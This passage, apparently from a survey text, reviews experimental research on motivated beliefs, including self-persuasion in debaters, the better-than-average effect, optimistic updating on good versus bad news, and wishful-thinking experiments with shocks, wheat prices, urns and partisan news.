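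Half of all participants are in the top two, so accurate beliefs would average 50%. People who expected to persuade someone averaged 62.0%, and the others 57.8%. This difference of 4.2 percentage points lost statistical significance when one unusually pessimistic participant was left out. A second experiment with 400 people found a larger gap, 60.8% against 54.4%.

To find out whether confidence helps persuaders, the experimenters gave them feedback that was right only three times in four, so some became more confident by luck than others with the same results. Each persuader then told the listeners, in one fixed sentence, how likely they were to be in the top two. Listeners rated a persuader's chances about 0.3 points higher for every extra point of private confidence. About half of this increase came from the number the persuader stated, and the rest from how they came across.

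In sessions where the listeners first had a short lesson in spotting lies, confidence seemed to bring no advantage. But those results are hard to interpret, because the random feedback happened to match actual performance in nearly every case.

Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020) also found that people overestimate their performance more when they expect to persuade others, and that the added confidence makes them more persuasive. Their participants sought feedback in ways that were likely to bring good news, which may be one way people build this confidence.

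### Debaters who come to believe their side

Laboratory participants have little at stake and little practice at persuading. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022), in *Self-Persuasion*, instead studied 473 debaters from 58 countries who argued about 19 political motions at four international debating competitions. The organisers assign sides at random, so any average difference in belief between the two sides must come from the assignment. Debaters had 15 minutes to prepare, and just before they spoke they answered questions with incentives for accuracy.

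Debaters arguing for a motion put the probability that facts helping their case were true 7.2 points higher than their opponents did. They were also 5.9 points more confident that their side would win most of the debates on the same motion in other rooms. Each gap was about a quarter of a standard deviation, and neither closed after an hour of hearing the other side's arguments. The debaters also divided money between charities, and before the debate, the side they were on had no clear effect on how they divided it.

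Schwardmann and colleagues estimate that the effect, averaged over the three measures, is about a fifth of the typical laboratory result. They suggest that laboratory researchers may have picked unusually divisive issues, and that journals may have favoured large effects. More experienced debaters shifted their factual beliefs about half as much as less experienced ones, but shifted their confidence just as much. Raising the prize for accuracy from €5 to €50 made no difference to factual beliefs. It roughly halved the gap in confidence, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out chance.

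The bias cost the debaters little. They lost an average of €0.19 from a €5 prize and €2 from a €50 prize compared with the competition's judges, who answered the same questions without having a side. Debaters whose beliefs happened to fit their assigned side also received higher scores, so a speaker who cares about winning may gain more from the bias than they lose.

These results don't prove that the debaters believed what they wanted to. Someone who spends 15 minutes thinking of arguments for one side has collected lopsided evidence, and may make the honest mistake of not allowing for that. Schwardmann and colleagues find that one-sided preparation does explain part of the effect. The Munich experiment is better evidence of a motive, since nobody there had to prepare a case before stating their beliefs.

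In *Replicating Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (AER 2022)*, Brunetti, Cameron and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the debating data and confirmed the main findings. They also compared debaters' factual beliefs with their answers at the start of each competition. People arguing for a motion had moved 9.3 points towards it, while people arguing against had not moved detectably. Schwardmann and colleagues, who used the judges as their benchmark, had concluded that both sides shifted equally. It is therefore fairly certain that assigning people a side drives their beliefs apart, but less clear whether both sides move.

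### What people remember of their own failures

Bénabou and Tirole's model depends on people forgetting bad news after they have taken it in. In an experiment by Zimmermann (2020), negative feedback changed people's beliefs at first, but the effect faded with time. Accuracy incentives reduced the bias, as expected if people forget less when being wrong has worse consequences. Schwardmann and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that beliefs respond to the consequences of error, but they also cite studies in which incentives made no difference.

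Huffman, Raymond and Shvets found selective memory in people with years of experience and a lot of money at stake. *Beliefs and Misbeliefs* (Bénabou, 2021) describes a 2017 draft of their study, which they published in 2022. The study followed 239 managers who each ran a food and drink store. Every quarter, the company ranked the managers against each other and paid bonuses worth up to 150% of base salary. The researchers offered the managers money to recall their rank in an earlier quarter, and the managers knew the researchers had the true rank.

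Of these managers, 68% remembered a better rank than they had achieved. The worse the result, the more likely they were to misremember it and the larger the error. Part of that pattern could be mechanical, since a manager who came last can only err upwards, but random errors would not lead two-thirds of all managers to remember a better rank. The managers were also overconfident about their next result, and their forecasts followed the performance they remembered, even after the researchers accounted for actual performance.

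It is less clear whether this overconfidence helped them. The overconfident managers did better than other managers on quarterly profit but had lower customer service ratings, and their overall rank was not significantly different. A manager might forget a bad quarter to stay motivated or to avoid the pain of thinking about it, and the recall data fit both explanations.

Bénabou also describes newer research on memories of things other than ability. A 2021 study by Müller followed 4,000 people in a farming region of Kenya. At 22, they wanted 3.3 children on average. Ten years later they had about 4.0, and remembered having wanted 3.7. Their recollections were a weighted average, roughly 40% the number they had originally wanted and 60% the number they had.

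People often reconstruct old opinions from their present circumstances without any motive, so some of this misremembering may be an honest mistake. The errors came mostly from people who had many more children than they had planned, which fits a wish not to think of a child as unwanted. But people with fewer children than planned still had years to have more, so they had less reason to remember the plan differently, whether or not the errors were motivated.

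### When a better means exists

The difference between means and ends matters most when circumstances change. Suppose the researcher finds a co-author who holds her to the plan she makes today. She will then apply whenever the application is worth the effort, whatever she feels like next month. These are her average payoffs, before she knows whether her work is strong:

| Researcher's situation | 9 months in 10 are quiet | Half of months are quiet |
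|---|---|---|
| Always forgets criticism | 27 | 15 |
| Always remembers criticism | 25.75 | 18.75 |
| Remembers, and has the co-author | 28 | 20 |

Without the co-author, she does better by forgetting when most months are quiet, and worse when half of them are busy. With the co-author, she gains nothing by forgetting and could only lose by misjudging her chances. Similarly, an applicant trying to persuade an employer has less need to believe she is brilliant if she can show a certified test score. Schwardmann and van der Weele expect more overconfidence where true ability is hard to measure.

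When a belief is useful for motivation, the helpful bias can be toward pessimism. A student who only needs to pass may stop studying if she thinks she is clever, so it helps her to attribute her earlier good marks to luck. A smoker trying to quit does better to exaggerate the danger of smoking. By contrast, someone who just enjoys thinking well of herself would want to feel clever even if it made her lazy. Bénabou and Tirole therefore propose testing whether people's opinions of themselves fall when confidence would make them work less.

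Some evidence supports this flexibility. Bénabou and Tirole cite an experiment by Charness, Rustichini and van de Ven in which people facing a competition became overconfident only when overconfidence gave them a strategic advantage. However, Schwardmann and van der Weele caution that people in such studies may state more confidence than they privately have.

The woman at risk of Huntington disease could have either reason for estimating her odds at one in ten. If the estimate mainly gets her to work in the morning, a good routine or a bonus might do the same, and she would then lose little by hearing the true odds. If it spares her dread, she would still have that reason to believe it even with the routine or the bonus, and hearing the true odds would still hurt.

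## Optimism bias and unequal responses to good and bad news

Optimism bias is the tendency to expect better outcomes than the evidence supports, whatever the cause. If hopeful beliefs comfort people or keep them working, optimism should be common, and surveys suggest that it is. In a 1981 study, the psychologist Ola Svenson found that 77% of Swedish drivers thought they drove more safely than the median driver in the room. Only half of drivers can be safer than the median, so many researchers have taken figures like Svenson's as proof that people overrate themselves.

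### How 70% of drivers can reasonably think they are good

Benoît and Dubra (2011), in *Apparent Overconfidence*, argued that people who make no mistakes could produce such figures. Suppose half of drivers are good and never crash, while the other half are bad and have a 60% chance of crashing in their first year. At the start, nobody knows which kind they are. Of 100 drivers, 50 good ones and 20 bad ones finish the year without a crash. By Bayes' rule, each of these 70 should put their chance of being good at 50 ÷ 70, or about 0.71. So 70% of drivers think they are probably good, and all of them have read the evidence correctly. The 30 who crashed know they are bad, so the average belief across all 100 is 0.5, which equals the actual share of good drivers.

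A survey would not distinguish these drivers from the overconfident shop workers in Köszegi's model, even though wishes influence only the shop workers' beliefs.

On difficult tasks, most people rank themselves below average, and the same reasoning can explain this. If half of all drivers were good, and only good drivers could pass some advanced test, which 60% of them did, then the 70% of drivers who failed would each be right to put their chance of being good at 0.29.

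Some answers are too rosy for this explanation. Benoît, Dubra and Moore (2013), in *Does the Better-Than-Average Effect Show That People Are Overconfident?*, considered a fraction x of people who each see at least a probability q of being in the top y of the population. They proved that these people can all be reasoning correctly only if

q × x ≤ y

The average probability across the whole population has to equal y, and this group alone contributes at least q × x, so q × x can't exceed y. The 70 careful drivers just meet this limit, since 0.71 × 0.7 is about 0.5. In Svenson's American sample, 82.5% of drivers placed themselves in the top 30% for skill. If each of them thought this at least 50% likely, q × x is about 0.41, which is above 0.3, so some of them must have been overconfident.

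Svenson's drivers had no money at stake and did not say how sure they were. Benoît, Dubra and Moore therefore ran two experiments in which people could bet on their results in an easy quiz, and both found real overconfidence. Of four other studies they considered adequate tests, two found overconfidence and two did not.

Even real overconfidence could be an honest mistake. Researchers test whether people's wishes play a part by measuring how their beliefs change when they receive news. Asymmetric updating means responding more to good news than to bad news of equal strength, or the reverse.

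### Good and bad news about future misfortunes

Sharot, Korn and Dolan (2011) asked people to estimate their lifetime risk of 80 unpleasant events, such as illnesses and crimes. After each estimate, people saw how common the event was in the population, and later they estimated all the risks again. Someone who had guessed 40% and learned that the average was 30% had received good news, while someone who had guessed 20% had received bad news. People changed their estimates more after good news than after bad news. Drobner (2020), in *Motivated Beliefs and Anticipation of Uncertainty Resolution*, listed 15 studies on this question from psychology and neuroscience, and 14 found this optimistic updating. Most used versions of the same task, though, so they could share any flaw in it.

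Shah, Harris and colleagues (2016) argued that there is such a flaw, and that it can make unbiased people look optimistic. One possible cause is that the scale has more room for error on one side of the true figure than on the other. Suppose a bad event has a frequency of 30% and people guess at random between 0 and 100%. On average, those who guess too high are off by 35 points and those who guess too low are off by 15. If everyone then moves halfway to the true figure, the first group moves an average of 17.5 points after good news, and the second moves 7.5 points after bad news.

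People can also be wrong about the average risk. Someone might put their own risk of robbery at 10% and the average person's at 40%. If they learn that the average is 30%, the experimenter classes this as bad news, because 30% is higher than their estimate of their own risk. But robbery is rarer than they thought, so the news is good.

A subtler problem is that even perfect Bayesians can change their estimates more after good news than after bad news. Suppose a woman has good reason to think that her odds of an illness (the probability that she gets it divided by the probability that she doesn't) are half the average odds. If she believes that the average risk is 40%, she puts her own at 25%. When she learns that the average is actually 30%, she should lower her estimate by 7.4 points. If she had believed that the average was 20%, she would have put her own risk at 11.1%, and learning the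 true average should raise her estimate by 6.5 points. She follows Bayes' rule and is wrong about the average by 10 points in both cases, but her estimate changes more after the good news. For people with above-average odds, bad news produces the larger change.

Garrett and Sharot (2017), in *Optimistic update bias holds firm*, answered these criticisms. Two earlier studies had asked people to estimate the average risk as well as their own, which prevents the misclassification, and the bias remained. In one of those studies, the odds participants gave for themselves were on average close to the odds they gave for other people, so the Bayesian effect should have been small. Garrett and Sharot also simulated people who guess at random and confirmed that a set of mostly rare events produces false optimism about unpleasant events and false pessimism about pleasant ones. Shah and colleagues had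 used such a set and found this same combination.

For a new experiment, Garrett and Sharot chose 54 everyday events with frequencies centred on 50% and asked 142 people to estimate their chances of experiencing each one in the next month. For unpleasant events, people changed their estimates by 10.7 percentage points after good news and 6.6 after bad news. For pleasant events, the changes were 8.7 points after good news and 7.8 after bad news. Both differences were statistically significant after allowing for the size of people's first errors and how well they remembered the figures.

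Burton, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Optimism where there is none*, tested the method on neutral events, which people have little reason to hope for or fear. In three studies with 300 participants in total, they still found apparently biased updating, and the results varied with the sample and the method of analysis. Wishful thinking can't explain a bias about neutral events. But when Garrett and Sharot repeated this work in 2023, they found no bias for such events.

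Other evidence favours a real bias. Drobner cites studies in which the asymmetry disappeared in people with clinical depression and shrank in people who felt under immediate threat. A purely statistical effect would be unlikely to depend on mood. However, depressed people may start with gloomier estimates, which would change how any artefact affects their results.

### Feedback about one's own ability

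Nobody knows a participant's true risk of robbery, so it is hard to say how much their estimate should change. Economists avoid this problem by asking about something they can check, usually whether a person scored in the top half of a group on an intelligence test. They then give the person feedback with a known accuracy.

They also pay people to report their beliefs honestly. One common method, matching probabilities, offers two ways to win the same prize. In *Managing Self-Confidence*, Mobius, Niederle and colleagues (2011) used a prize of $3. A participant could win it by having scored in the top half on a test, or through a lottery with a randomly drawn chance of winning. She stated the chance of winning that would make the lottery as attractive to her as relying on her test score. If the computer drew a higher chance, she played the lottery. Otherwise, she won the prize if she had scored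 in the top half.

Suppose she thinks she has a 60% chance of being in the top half. If she states 80% and the computer draws 70%, she gives up a 70% chance of winning for a 60% one. If she states 40% and the computer draws 50%, she has to play a lottery that is worse than her own prospects. In general, if she believes p and states r, her chance of winning is

r × p + (1 − r²) ÷ 2

With p = 0.6, her chance of winning the prize is 0.68 if she states 0.6 and 0.66 if she states 0.4 or 0.8. She does best by answering honestly, however she feels about risk, because there is only one prize and she always wants a higher chance of it.

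The feedback in this experiment was right 75% of the time. "Top half" was therefore three times as likely to appear for someone in the top half as for someone in the bottom half. A Bayesian multiplies her odds by 3 after good news and divides them by 3 after bad news. From 60%, she should go up to 82% or down to 33%. These changes differ in percentage points even though the two pieces of news are equally strong, so researchers compare changes in the logarithm of the odds:

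- After good news: new log odds = δ × old log odds + β_G × ln 3
- After bad news: new log odds = δ × old log odds − β_B × ln 3

For a perfect Bayesian, δ, β_G and β_B all equal 1. If β_G and β_B are both below 1, a person reacts too little to both good and bad news, which researchers call conservatism. If β_G is larger than β_B, she updates optimistically.

Eil and Rao (2011) ran some of the first experiments of this kind, giving people feedback on their intelligence and looks. According to Mobius and colleagues, people's beliefs were harder to predict after bad news than after good news, and they depended less on how strong the news was.

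Mobius and colleagues gave 1,058 students a four-minute intelligence quiz and then four pieces of feedback each. Their main analysis covered 656 students, excluding those who had ever changed their beliefs in the wrong direction or had never changed them at all. On average, these students changed their beliefs only 35% as much as Bayes' rule required, and 15% more after good news than after bad. Students who received two good reports and two bad ones ended up more confident than they had started, even though the reports cancel out.

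Students who did well on the quiz were just as conservative and asymmetric as those who did badly, which is evidence against the explanation that people are simply bad at probability. A month later, Mobius and colleagues ran an ego-free control, in which the news had no bearing on the students' opinion of themselves. In it, 78 of the students estimated the chance that a robot was a high performer, starting from about the same probability they had given for themselves. Their updating was much closer to the Bayesian benchmark than it had been when the news was about them. This is the best evidence in the experiment that wishes affect updating, although only 39 of the 78 passed the checks for wrong or missing updates.

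It is less obvious why people who want to feel clever would underreact to good news too. In Mobius and colleagues' model, someone who responds strongly to good news and weakly to bad has beliefs that swing widely, so when she decides whether to take on a project, she may be confident enough to accept one she is unfit for. Reacting less to all news lets her keep a pleasant belief with less risk of a bad decision. But motives can't fully explain conservatism, because psychologists have also found it in tasks with no bearing on self-image.

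The 2022 version of *Managing Self-Confidence* adds that changes in confidence affected whether people entered a competition, and that the effect was similar for more and less biased people. People apparently do not correct for their bias when they act, so the choices a preference learner observed would reflect their biased beliefs.

### People who like to bet on themselves

The matching probabilities method assumes that people care only about winning the prize. Benoît, Dubra and Romagnoli (2020), in *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters*, suspected that people also enjoy winning through their own ability. With the standard method, participants in Amsterdam and Munich put their chance of being in the top half at 64% on average. The average fell to 54.5% with a new method, in which both ways of winning depended on the participant's own performance. An accurate average would be 50%,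 so at least 68% of the apparent overconfidence did not come from people's beliefs. By this estimate, people reported 1.18 times their true belief.

The same habit could look like asymmetric updating. Suppose a perfect Bayesian believes 50% but states 59%. After good news she believes 75% and states 88.5%, and after bad news she believes 25% and states 29.5%. An experimenter who starts from her stated 59% expects it to rise by 22 points after good news or fall by 27 after bad. It moves 29.5 points either way, so she seems to overreact more to good news. The ego-free control does not rule this out, because people may get no such pleasure from betting on a robot. But this exaggeration would not explain why students with two good and two bad reports became more confident, since a Bayesian's stated belief would have returned to where it started.

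### When people expect to learn the truth

Other experiments on ability found no tendency to favor good news, and Ertac (2011) and Coutts (2019) found that people gave more weight to bad news. Buser, Gerhards and van der Weele (2018), in *Responsiveness to feedback as a personal trait*, gave 297 Danish students six pieces of feedback on each of three tasks. When a task mattered more to a student's field of study, the student started out more confident and updated more conservatively, but not more asymmetrically.

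Buser and colleagues also found that people changed their estimates in the wrong direction about twice as often after bad news as after good news, but more often left them unchanged after good news. The measured asymmetry can therefore depend on which mistakes a researcher excludes. If people who raise their estimates after bad news are fooling themselves, excluding them as confused removes some of the evidence for motivated beliefs.

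Drobner suggested that the results might conflict because only some participants expected to learn the truth. Coutts had told participants that they would, whereas participants in the life-events experiments could not find out during the session whether they would one day get cancer. A flattering belief gives little pleasure if it is about to be proved wrong, and it may lead to disappointment.

To test this idea, Drobner had 200 people in Munich take an intelligence test in groups of four and estimate their rank. Half then learned that they would see their true rank at the end, and the other half learned that they never would. Next, everyone found out whether they had beaten one randomly chosen member of their group.

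People who would never see their rank moved their estimate of it a further 0.67 places after good news, but only 0.08 after bad, for each additional place that Bayes' rule required. They did lower their estimates after bad news, but by about the same amount whether Bayes' rule required a small change or a large one. Among people who would soon see their rank, the figures were 0.53 after good news and 0.65 after bad, which did not differ significantly. People who expected never to see their rank also rated the test as more important for their studies and careers if they had received good news, while those who expected to see it did not.

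Each of these four figures comes from only 50 people, and average beliefs after the feedback did not differ significantly from the Bayesian benchmark in either half. Batmanov and Grigoryeva (2023), in *Motivated Beliefs & Anticipation of Uncertainty Resolution*, reproduced all of Drobner's results from the original data. When they excluded participants who had made basic errors in updating, several of the main estimates were no longer statistically significant, perhaps because the sample was smaller.

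*Motivated Beliefs Under Delayed Uncertainty Resolution* (Cordes, Friedrichsen and Schudy, 2025) reports an experiment in which participants learned their true rank four weeks after receiving feedback, rather than immediately or never. They gave less weight to unfavourable than to favourable feedback, so a month may be long enough for people to enjoy a flattering belief.

### How strong the evidence is now

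Of the eight economics experiments on ability that Drobner listed, two found optimism, two found pessimism and three found neither. The eighth found optimism only later, as people's memory of bad feedback faded. Drobner's explanation doesn't settle the disagreement, because most of these experiments never told participants whether they would learn the truth. Ertac's experiment and Eil and Rao's, for example, had opposite results, although neither told participants this.

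Later studies have made it clearer when to expect optimism. According to UniDistance, a Swiss university, Drobner and Goerg (2024) found that people updated more optimistically when a test mattered more to their self-image. This conflicts with what Buser and colleagues found, which was that personal relevance increased only conservatism. Cavalan, de Gardelle and Vergnaud (2023) repeated and extended an earlier experiment on people's beliefs about their absolute performance, rather than their rank, and again found no bias.

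*Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning* (2024) tested how more than 1,500 people respond to good and bad news that is not about them, on subjects such as cancer survival rates and infant mortality. Most people expected the good news to make others happier, but participants did not trust it more than the bad news. The estimate was precise enough to rule out a bias even a third as large as those found for politics and personal performance. The happiness a belief brings therefore does not seem to be enough on its own to distort how people interpret new information.

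The evidence that people update too little on news of any kind (conservatism) is now much stronger than the evidence that they update more on good news than on bad (optimistic updating). Optimistic updating probably does occur when news bears on a person's self-image and the truth will stay hidden for a while, but the evidence doesn't support treating it as a general rule. Studies of life events find it more consistently, but most of them rely on a disputed task. In feedback experiments, more able people receive more good news, so those who hear good news may differ in other ways from those who hear bad news. Experiments that assign the stakes at random avoid this problem.

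The woman at risk of Huntington disease is in a situation that favours optimism, since the news concerns her own future and she may not learn the truth for years. If she booked a test, Drobner's results suggest that she might take bad news more seriously. A preference learner could not safely describe her optimism with a single number, even if it had measured one in another part of her life. Buser and colleagues found that conservatism tended to carry over from one task to another, but that favouring good news did not reliably do so.

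## Experiments that change what people want to be true

Researchers can randomly assign financial stakes, unlike intelligence, and so influence what people want to be true. For example, they can choose at random who will lose money if the price of wheat rises and who will lose money if it falls, show both groups the same evidence, and compare their beliefs. Honest mistakes in reading the evidence, even large ones, should be the same on average in both groups. If the groups still disagree, the likely cause is what they want to be true.

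This reasoning can fail in two ways. People may have practical reasons to study one side of the evidence more closely, as debaters do when they prepare a case, and then the groups no longer have the same evidence. They may also have reasons to report something they don't believe, so the groups' answers differ even though their beliefs are the same.

### Patterns that may bring a shock

Engelmann and colleagues ran five experiments of this kind with 1,714 people, partly to test their formula for self-deception. In the first, 60 people in Amsterdam saw a striped patch for 0.15 seconds and said whether it tilted left or right. In some rounds a left tilt meant a one-in-three chance of an electric shock within eight seconds, and in others a right tilt did. The shock was at a strength the person had earlier rated at 7 to 9 on a ten-point pain scale. Participants' answers had no effect on the shock,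 so they would earn the most money by reporting the tilt as accurately as possible.

A wishful thinker who is unsure which tilt she saw will favour the harmless one, so the gap between her accuracy on harmless and dangerous tilts measures her wishful thinking. In this experiment, people correctly identified 72.3% of harmless patterns and 68.6% of dangerous ones.

The next three experiments took place online and used losses of money instead of shocks:

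- 221 people did the same task. In one part they started with £25 and could lose £5 at a time, and in another they started with 50p and could lose 10p at a time. The gap was about 17 percentage points.
- 426 people watched eight patches in a row and judged whether the series came from a source that favoured left or right tilts. The gap was about 4 points.
- 407 people had up to 40 seconds to say whether most of 100 dots were red or blue. The gap was about 8.5 points.

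Across these four experiments, people correctly identified 78.1% of harmless patterns and 69.8% of dangerous ones. They would have been right half the time by guessing, so the threat removed nearly a third of their advantage over guessing. In all four, the gap was larger when the pattern was harder to read. In the shock experiment, it was 2.4 percentage points for the clearest tilts and about 8 for the least clear.

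Some participants might have thought that their answers caused the losses, which would give them a reason to choose the harmless answer whatever they saw. When the researchers asked what had determined the losses, 81% answered correctly, and this group still showed a gap of 8.3 points. Fear might also have made people worse at the task in general. If so, they should have done much better in rounds with no possible loss than in the threatening rounds as a whole. They did only 2.7 points better in the second experiment and no better in the dot task.

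The results also count against an explanation in which people gather evidence selectively but interpret it correctly, like the shop workers in Köszegi's model. People who follow Bayes' rule cannot be too hopeful on average, however selectively they gather evidence. In the shock experiment, participants also stated their confidence, and on average they put the probability that they had seen a dangerous pattern at 48.6%. The true rate was 50%, a small but statistically significant difference.

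In the fifth experiment, half of the 600 participants started with £16 and lost 50p whenever a bad pattern appeared, while the other half started with nothing and gained 50p whenever a good pattern appeared. Both groups could expect to finish with £8. People facing losses were 14 points more accurate when the pattern brought no loss, as wishful thinking would predict, but people facing gains were about 5 points less accurate when the pattern brought a gain.

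This pessimism may have been a form of insurance, since a participant who answers "no gain" can still win the accuracy bonus if the gain doesn't come. Supporting this, the pessimism was small and not statistically significant among people who said they enjoyed taking risks. People facing losses could insure themselves the same way, but Engelmann and colleagues think they are less likely to notice this. They conclude that fear drives wishful thinking more strongly than hope does. People facing losses did report more anxiety, and people facing gains reported more excitement.

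### Why higher stakes made little difference

According to the formula, wishful thinking should decrease as the accuracy bonus grows and increase as the feared outcome gets worse. Neither prediction held up well. The larger bonus was 20 times the smaller one in the shock experiment, 80 times in the second experiment and 200 times in the third and fourth. In the second experiment, the gap was 16.6 points with a 10p bonus and 17.0 points with an £8 bonus. With the larger bonus, people took longer to answer and reported concentrating harder, but they were more accurate only in the dot task.

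Raising the loss from 10p to £5 increased people's reported anxiety from 3.4 to 4.2 on a five-point scale. The gap grew by only 2.7 points, which could be due to chance.

The formula implies that wishful thinking is proportional to how bad the outcome is, whatever the value of λ, the mental difficulty of self-deception. A large λ therefore would not explain why bigger losses had so little effect, although it could explain the weak effect of the bonus, since a few pounds would then hardly matter.

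Engelmann and colleagues therefore propose a different model, in which people can deceive themselves freely up to a limit set by how clear the evidence is, but no further. A frightened person goes to that limit whether she stands to lose 10p or £5, and a bonus helps only if it leads her to get better evidence. This resembles Kunda's claim that people reach the conclusion they want only when they can make a plausible case for it.

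The dot task fits this account because people could improve their evidence by counting. Among the 38% who said they sometimes counted, the higher bonus reduced wishful thinking. It made no significant difference among the 53% who never counted. The 9% who always counted were right 88% of the time and showed no significant wishful thinking. These comparisons are weaker evidence than the main result because people chose whether to count, and those who counted may have differed in other ways.

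People also differed consistently in how prone they were to wishful thinking. Their wishful thinking in one half of the rounds correlated at about 0.5 with their wishful thinking in the other half, almost as high as the correlation for skill at the task. A preference learner that had watched someone in one of these tasks could therefore make a fair guess about how they would behave in more of the same task. We can't tell from this whether it could also guess their beliefs about health or money.

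### Farmers, bakers and the price of wheat

Perceptual tasks are quick, and a hopeful glance at a blurred pattern may have little in common with a considered forecast. Guy Mayraz's *Wishful Thinking* (2011), which shares its title with Caplin and Leahy's later paper, describes an experiment in which 145 Oxford students studied charts of past wheat prices and predicted a future price. "Farmers" would sell wheat at that future price, and "bakers" would have to buy it. Most students received £1 for every £1,000 of imaginary profit, plus a bonus for an accurate prediction.

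Farmers predicted prices £452 higher than bakers did, on a scale from £4,000 to £16,000. As in the perceptual tasks, the gap was larger when the evidence was less clear. It was £635 for the charts people felt least sure about and £269 for the others.

The gaps were £298, £569 and £645 in sessions with maximum bonuses of £1, £2 and £5 respectively. The increase could be chance, but the results are hard to reconcile with Brunnermeier and Parker's model. As Mayraz applies it to this experiment, multiplying the bonus by five should cut the bias to a fifth. The results fit better with the model in *Priors and Desires*, in which a person's beliefs lean towards what she wants to be true, regardless of how much she stands to lose by being wrong.

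The gap was £628 among confident students and £276 among the others. This suggests that the bias didn't come from students who thought prices were unpredictable and simply typed in the number they liked best, because then the least confident students should have been the most biased.

Hedging is a smaller problem, because it would make the measured gap smaller than the true one. A cautious farmer wants to win the bonus when prices are low and she needs the money, so she might predict a lower price than she expects. A more serious weakness is that Mayraz assigned roles to 12 whole sessions, not to individuals. Anything unusual about one session could have affected everyone in it, and the statistical tests do not account for this.

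*Farmers and Bakers* (Huseynov, Taylor and Martinez, 2022) tried to replicate the result online and found the reverse, with bakers predicting prices $427 higher than farmers did. Only farmers who were comfortable with risk were too hopeful. However, the replication was not exact. Participants could earn $10 for a prediction within $50 of the true price, but the paper describes no payment linked to the price itself. Farmers had little reason to hope for high prices if their profits were imaginary.

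In a separate experiment, Huseynov and colleagues asked cattle producers, as buyers or as sellers, to predict the market price of bulls. The producers were too optimistic, but the bias disappeared when they also saw breeding data about the bulls. This agrees with the earlier findings that clear evidence limits wishful thinking.

### Urns with unequal prizes

Price charts have no single correct reading, so Barron (2021), in *Belief Updating*, used urns, for which Bayes' rule gives exactly what a participant should believe. One urn held five blue balls and three red ones, and the other held three blue and five red. A computer picked an urn, and participants learned how likely each urn was to be picked, then saw five draws. A participant who started with a 50% chance for the mostly blue urn should have raised it to 62.5% after seeing one blue ball.

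For some participants, one of the urns also paid a larger prize. This gave them a reason to hedge, so Barron asked them about events with known probabilities, measured how far their answers differed from the true probabilities, and used those differences to correct their other answers. On average, participants' beliefs stayed close to the Bayesian benchmark, and they responded no more to good news than to bad. Barron also found no sizeable group of optimists among them.

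Coutts attached $80 prizes at random to events involving dice rolls, historical temperatures and participants' own quiz results. Participants gave more weight to bad news than to good, but they did the same when they had no stake in the outcome, so what they wanted was not the cause. An experimenter who had studied only the events with prizes could have mistaken this asymmetry for pessimism.

Prizes for good outcomes produced optimism among Oxford students but no bias in the urn experiment. The urn may have produced no bias because it leaves little to interpret. *Sorting Fact from Fiction* (2026), a study of how people judge true and false news, also describes more motivated reasoning about complex topics than about simple ones. But the urn experiment offered gains, whereas most of Engelmann and colleagues' participants faced losses, so fear may matter as much as ambiguity.

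### When two explanations fit the same evidence

In *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs*, Qiao (2026) kept the prizes and the urns but made the evidence open to interpretation. Participants saw two carts, each with an urn X and an urn Y. A computer chose a cart and an urn, and participants saw one ball from that urn without knowing which cart it came from. They then stated the probability that the computer had chosen X. In one part of the experiment, participants were paid the same whether the computer had chosen X or Y. In the other, they were paid more if it had chosen X, whatever probability they stated.

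The two carts are rival explanations of the ball. Suppose, with invented numbers, that X and Y are equally likely, as are the two carts, and that the ball is purple.

| | Purple balls in X | Purple balls in Y | Chance of a purple ball | Chance of X after a purple ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart A | 30% | 80% | 55% | 27% |
| Cart B | 70% | 30% | 50% | 70% |

A Bayesian considers both carts and puts the chance of X at 48%. Some people instead use only the explanation that fits the evidence better. Cart A makes a purple ball slightly more likely, so they consider only cart A and put the chance of X at 27%.

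Now suppose X pays more, and hoping for X leads people to give it 1.3 times the weight it deserves. The Bayesian moves from 48% to 54%. The person who picks one explanation now thinks cart B fits better, so she jumps from 27% to 75%. This small bias affects her much more because it changes which explanation she uses.

Qiao used the part with equal payments to sort participants by how they reasoned. More than 60% behaved like Bayesians, and about 17% picked the one explanation that fit best. Paying more for X raised people's stated probability of X by 1.7 percentage points overall. The increase was 8.4 points among people who picked one explanation and 0.5 points among the Bayesians.

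The evidence that people switch explanations is less direct. If they do, the effect should be largest when the two carts fit almost equally well. The estimates were in that direction but were not statistically significant. The size of the group is also uncertain, because a different statistical model put about a third of participants in it. Still, a small average effect can hide a group whose beliefs move a lot. This matters because a preference learner has to model one person rather than an average.

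### Testing beliefs that people already hold

Experimenters cannot randomly assign people to political parties. Democrats and Republicans also begin with different beliefs and follow different news, so they may reasonably draw different conclusions from the same report. Thaler (2024), in *The Fake News Effect*, avoided this problem by giving people messages from which a Bayesian could learn nothing about whether the source was honest.

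In one question, participants saw the number of murders and manslaughters per million Americans in 2008, when Barack Obama was elected president, and guessed the number for 2016. They chose a figure they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. They then received a message saying either that the true answer was higher than their guess or that it was lower. The message came from either "True News", which is always right, or "Fake News", which is always wrong, and participants had to judge which source had sent it.

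Suppose a woman guesses 50 and the message is "higher". True News would send this message if the answer were above 50, and she has already said that the chance of that is one half. Fake News would send it if the answer were below 50, and the chance of that is also one half. If she started out thinking that the two sources were equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

P(True News | "higher") = (½ × ½) ÷ (½ × ½ + ½ × ½) = ½

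The result would be the same if the message were "lower". It would also be the same if she tended to underreact to evidence or cling to her existing views, because the message contains no evidence about the source. If she trusts one message more than the other, she probably wants it to be true.

The 897 participants who passed the attention checks and preferred one party to the other thought messages that favoured their party were 9 percentage points more likely to come from True News than messages that favoured the other. The gap was statistically significant on eight of nine political topics and larger among strong partisans. Trust in messages about neutral questions, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States, fell in between, so people were both too trusting of welcome messages and too suspicious of unwelcome ones. Thaler found the same effect in a new sample a year later.

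On political topics, people also trusted Fake News about 6 points *more* than True News. Someone who has guessed too high will hear from Fake News that the answer is even higher, which is what she hopes to hear if she guessed high because she wanted the number to be high.

The method depends on people's first guesses being sincere and well considered. If people guess hastily at first and more thought moves them towards their party's view, a message that favours their party would seem more credible for a reason the experiment does not account for. Thaler found that people spent about as long on welcome messages as on unwelcome ones (14.6 seconds against 14.8), which makes this explanation less likely but does not rule it out. Researchers also cannot tell from the size of the trust gap whether a person has a strong wish or is easily swayed by a weak one.

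### What payments for accuracy can show

All these experimenters paid people for accurate answers. Ordinary surveys usually don't, and this matters most in politics. A Republican who thinks crime fell under Obama may tell a pollster it rose, because it feels good to support his side. Such answers are called partisan cheerleading. A preference learner that treated his answer as sincere would be wrong about his beliefs and might then misinterpret his choices.

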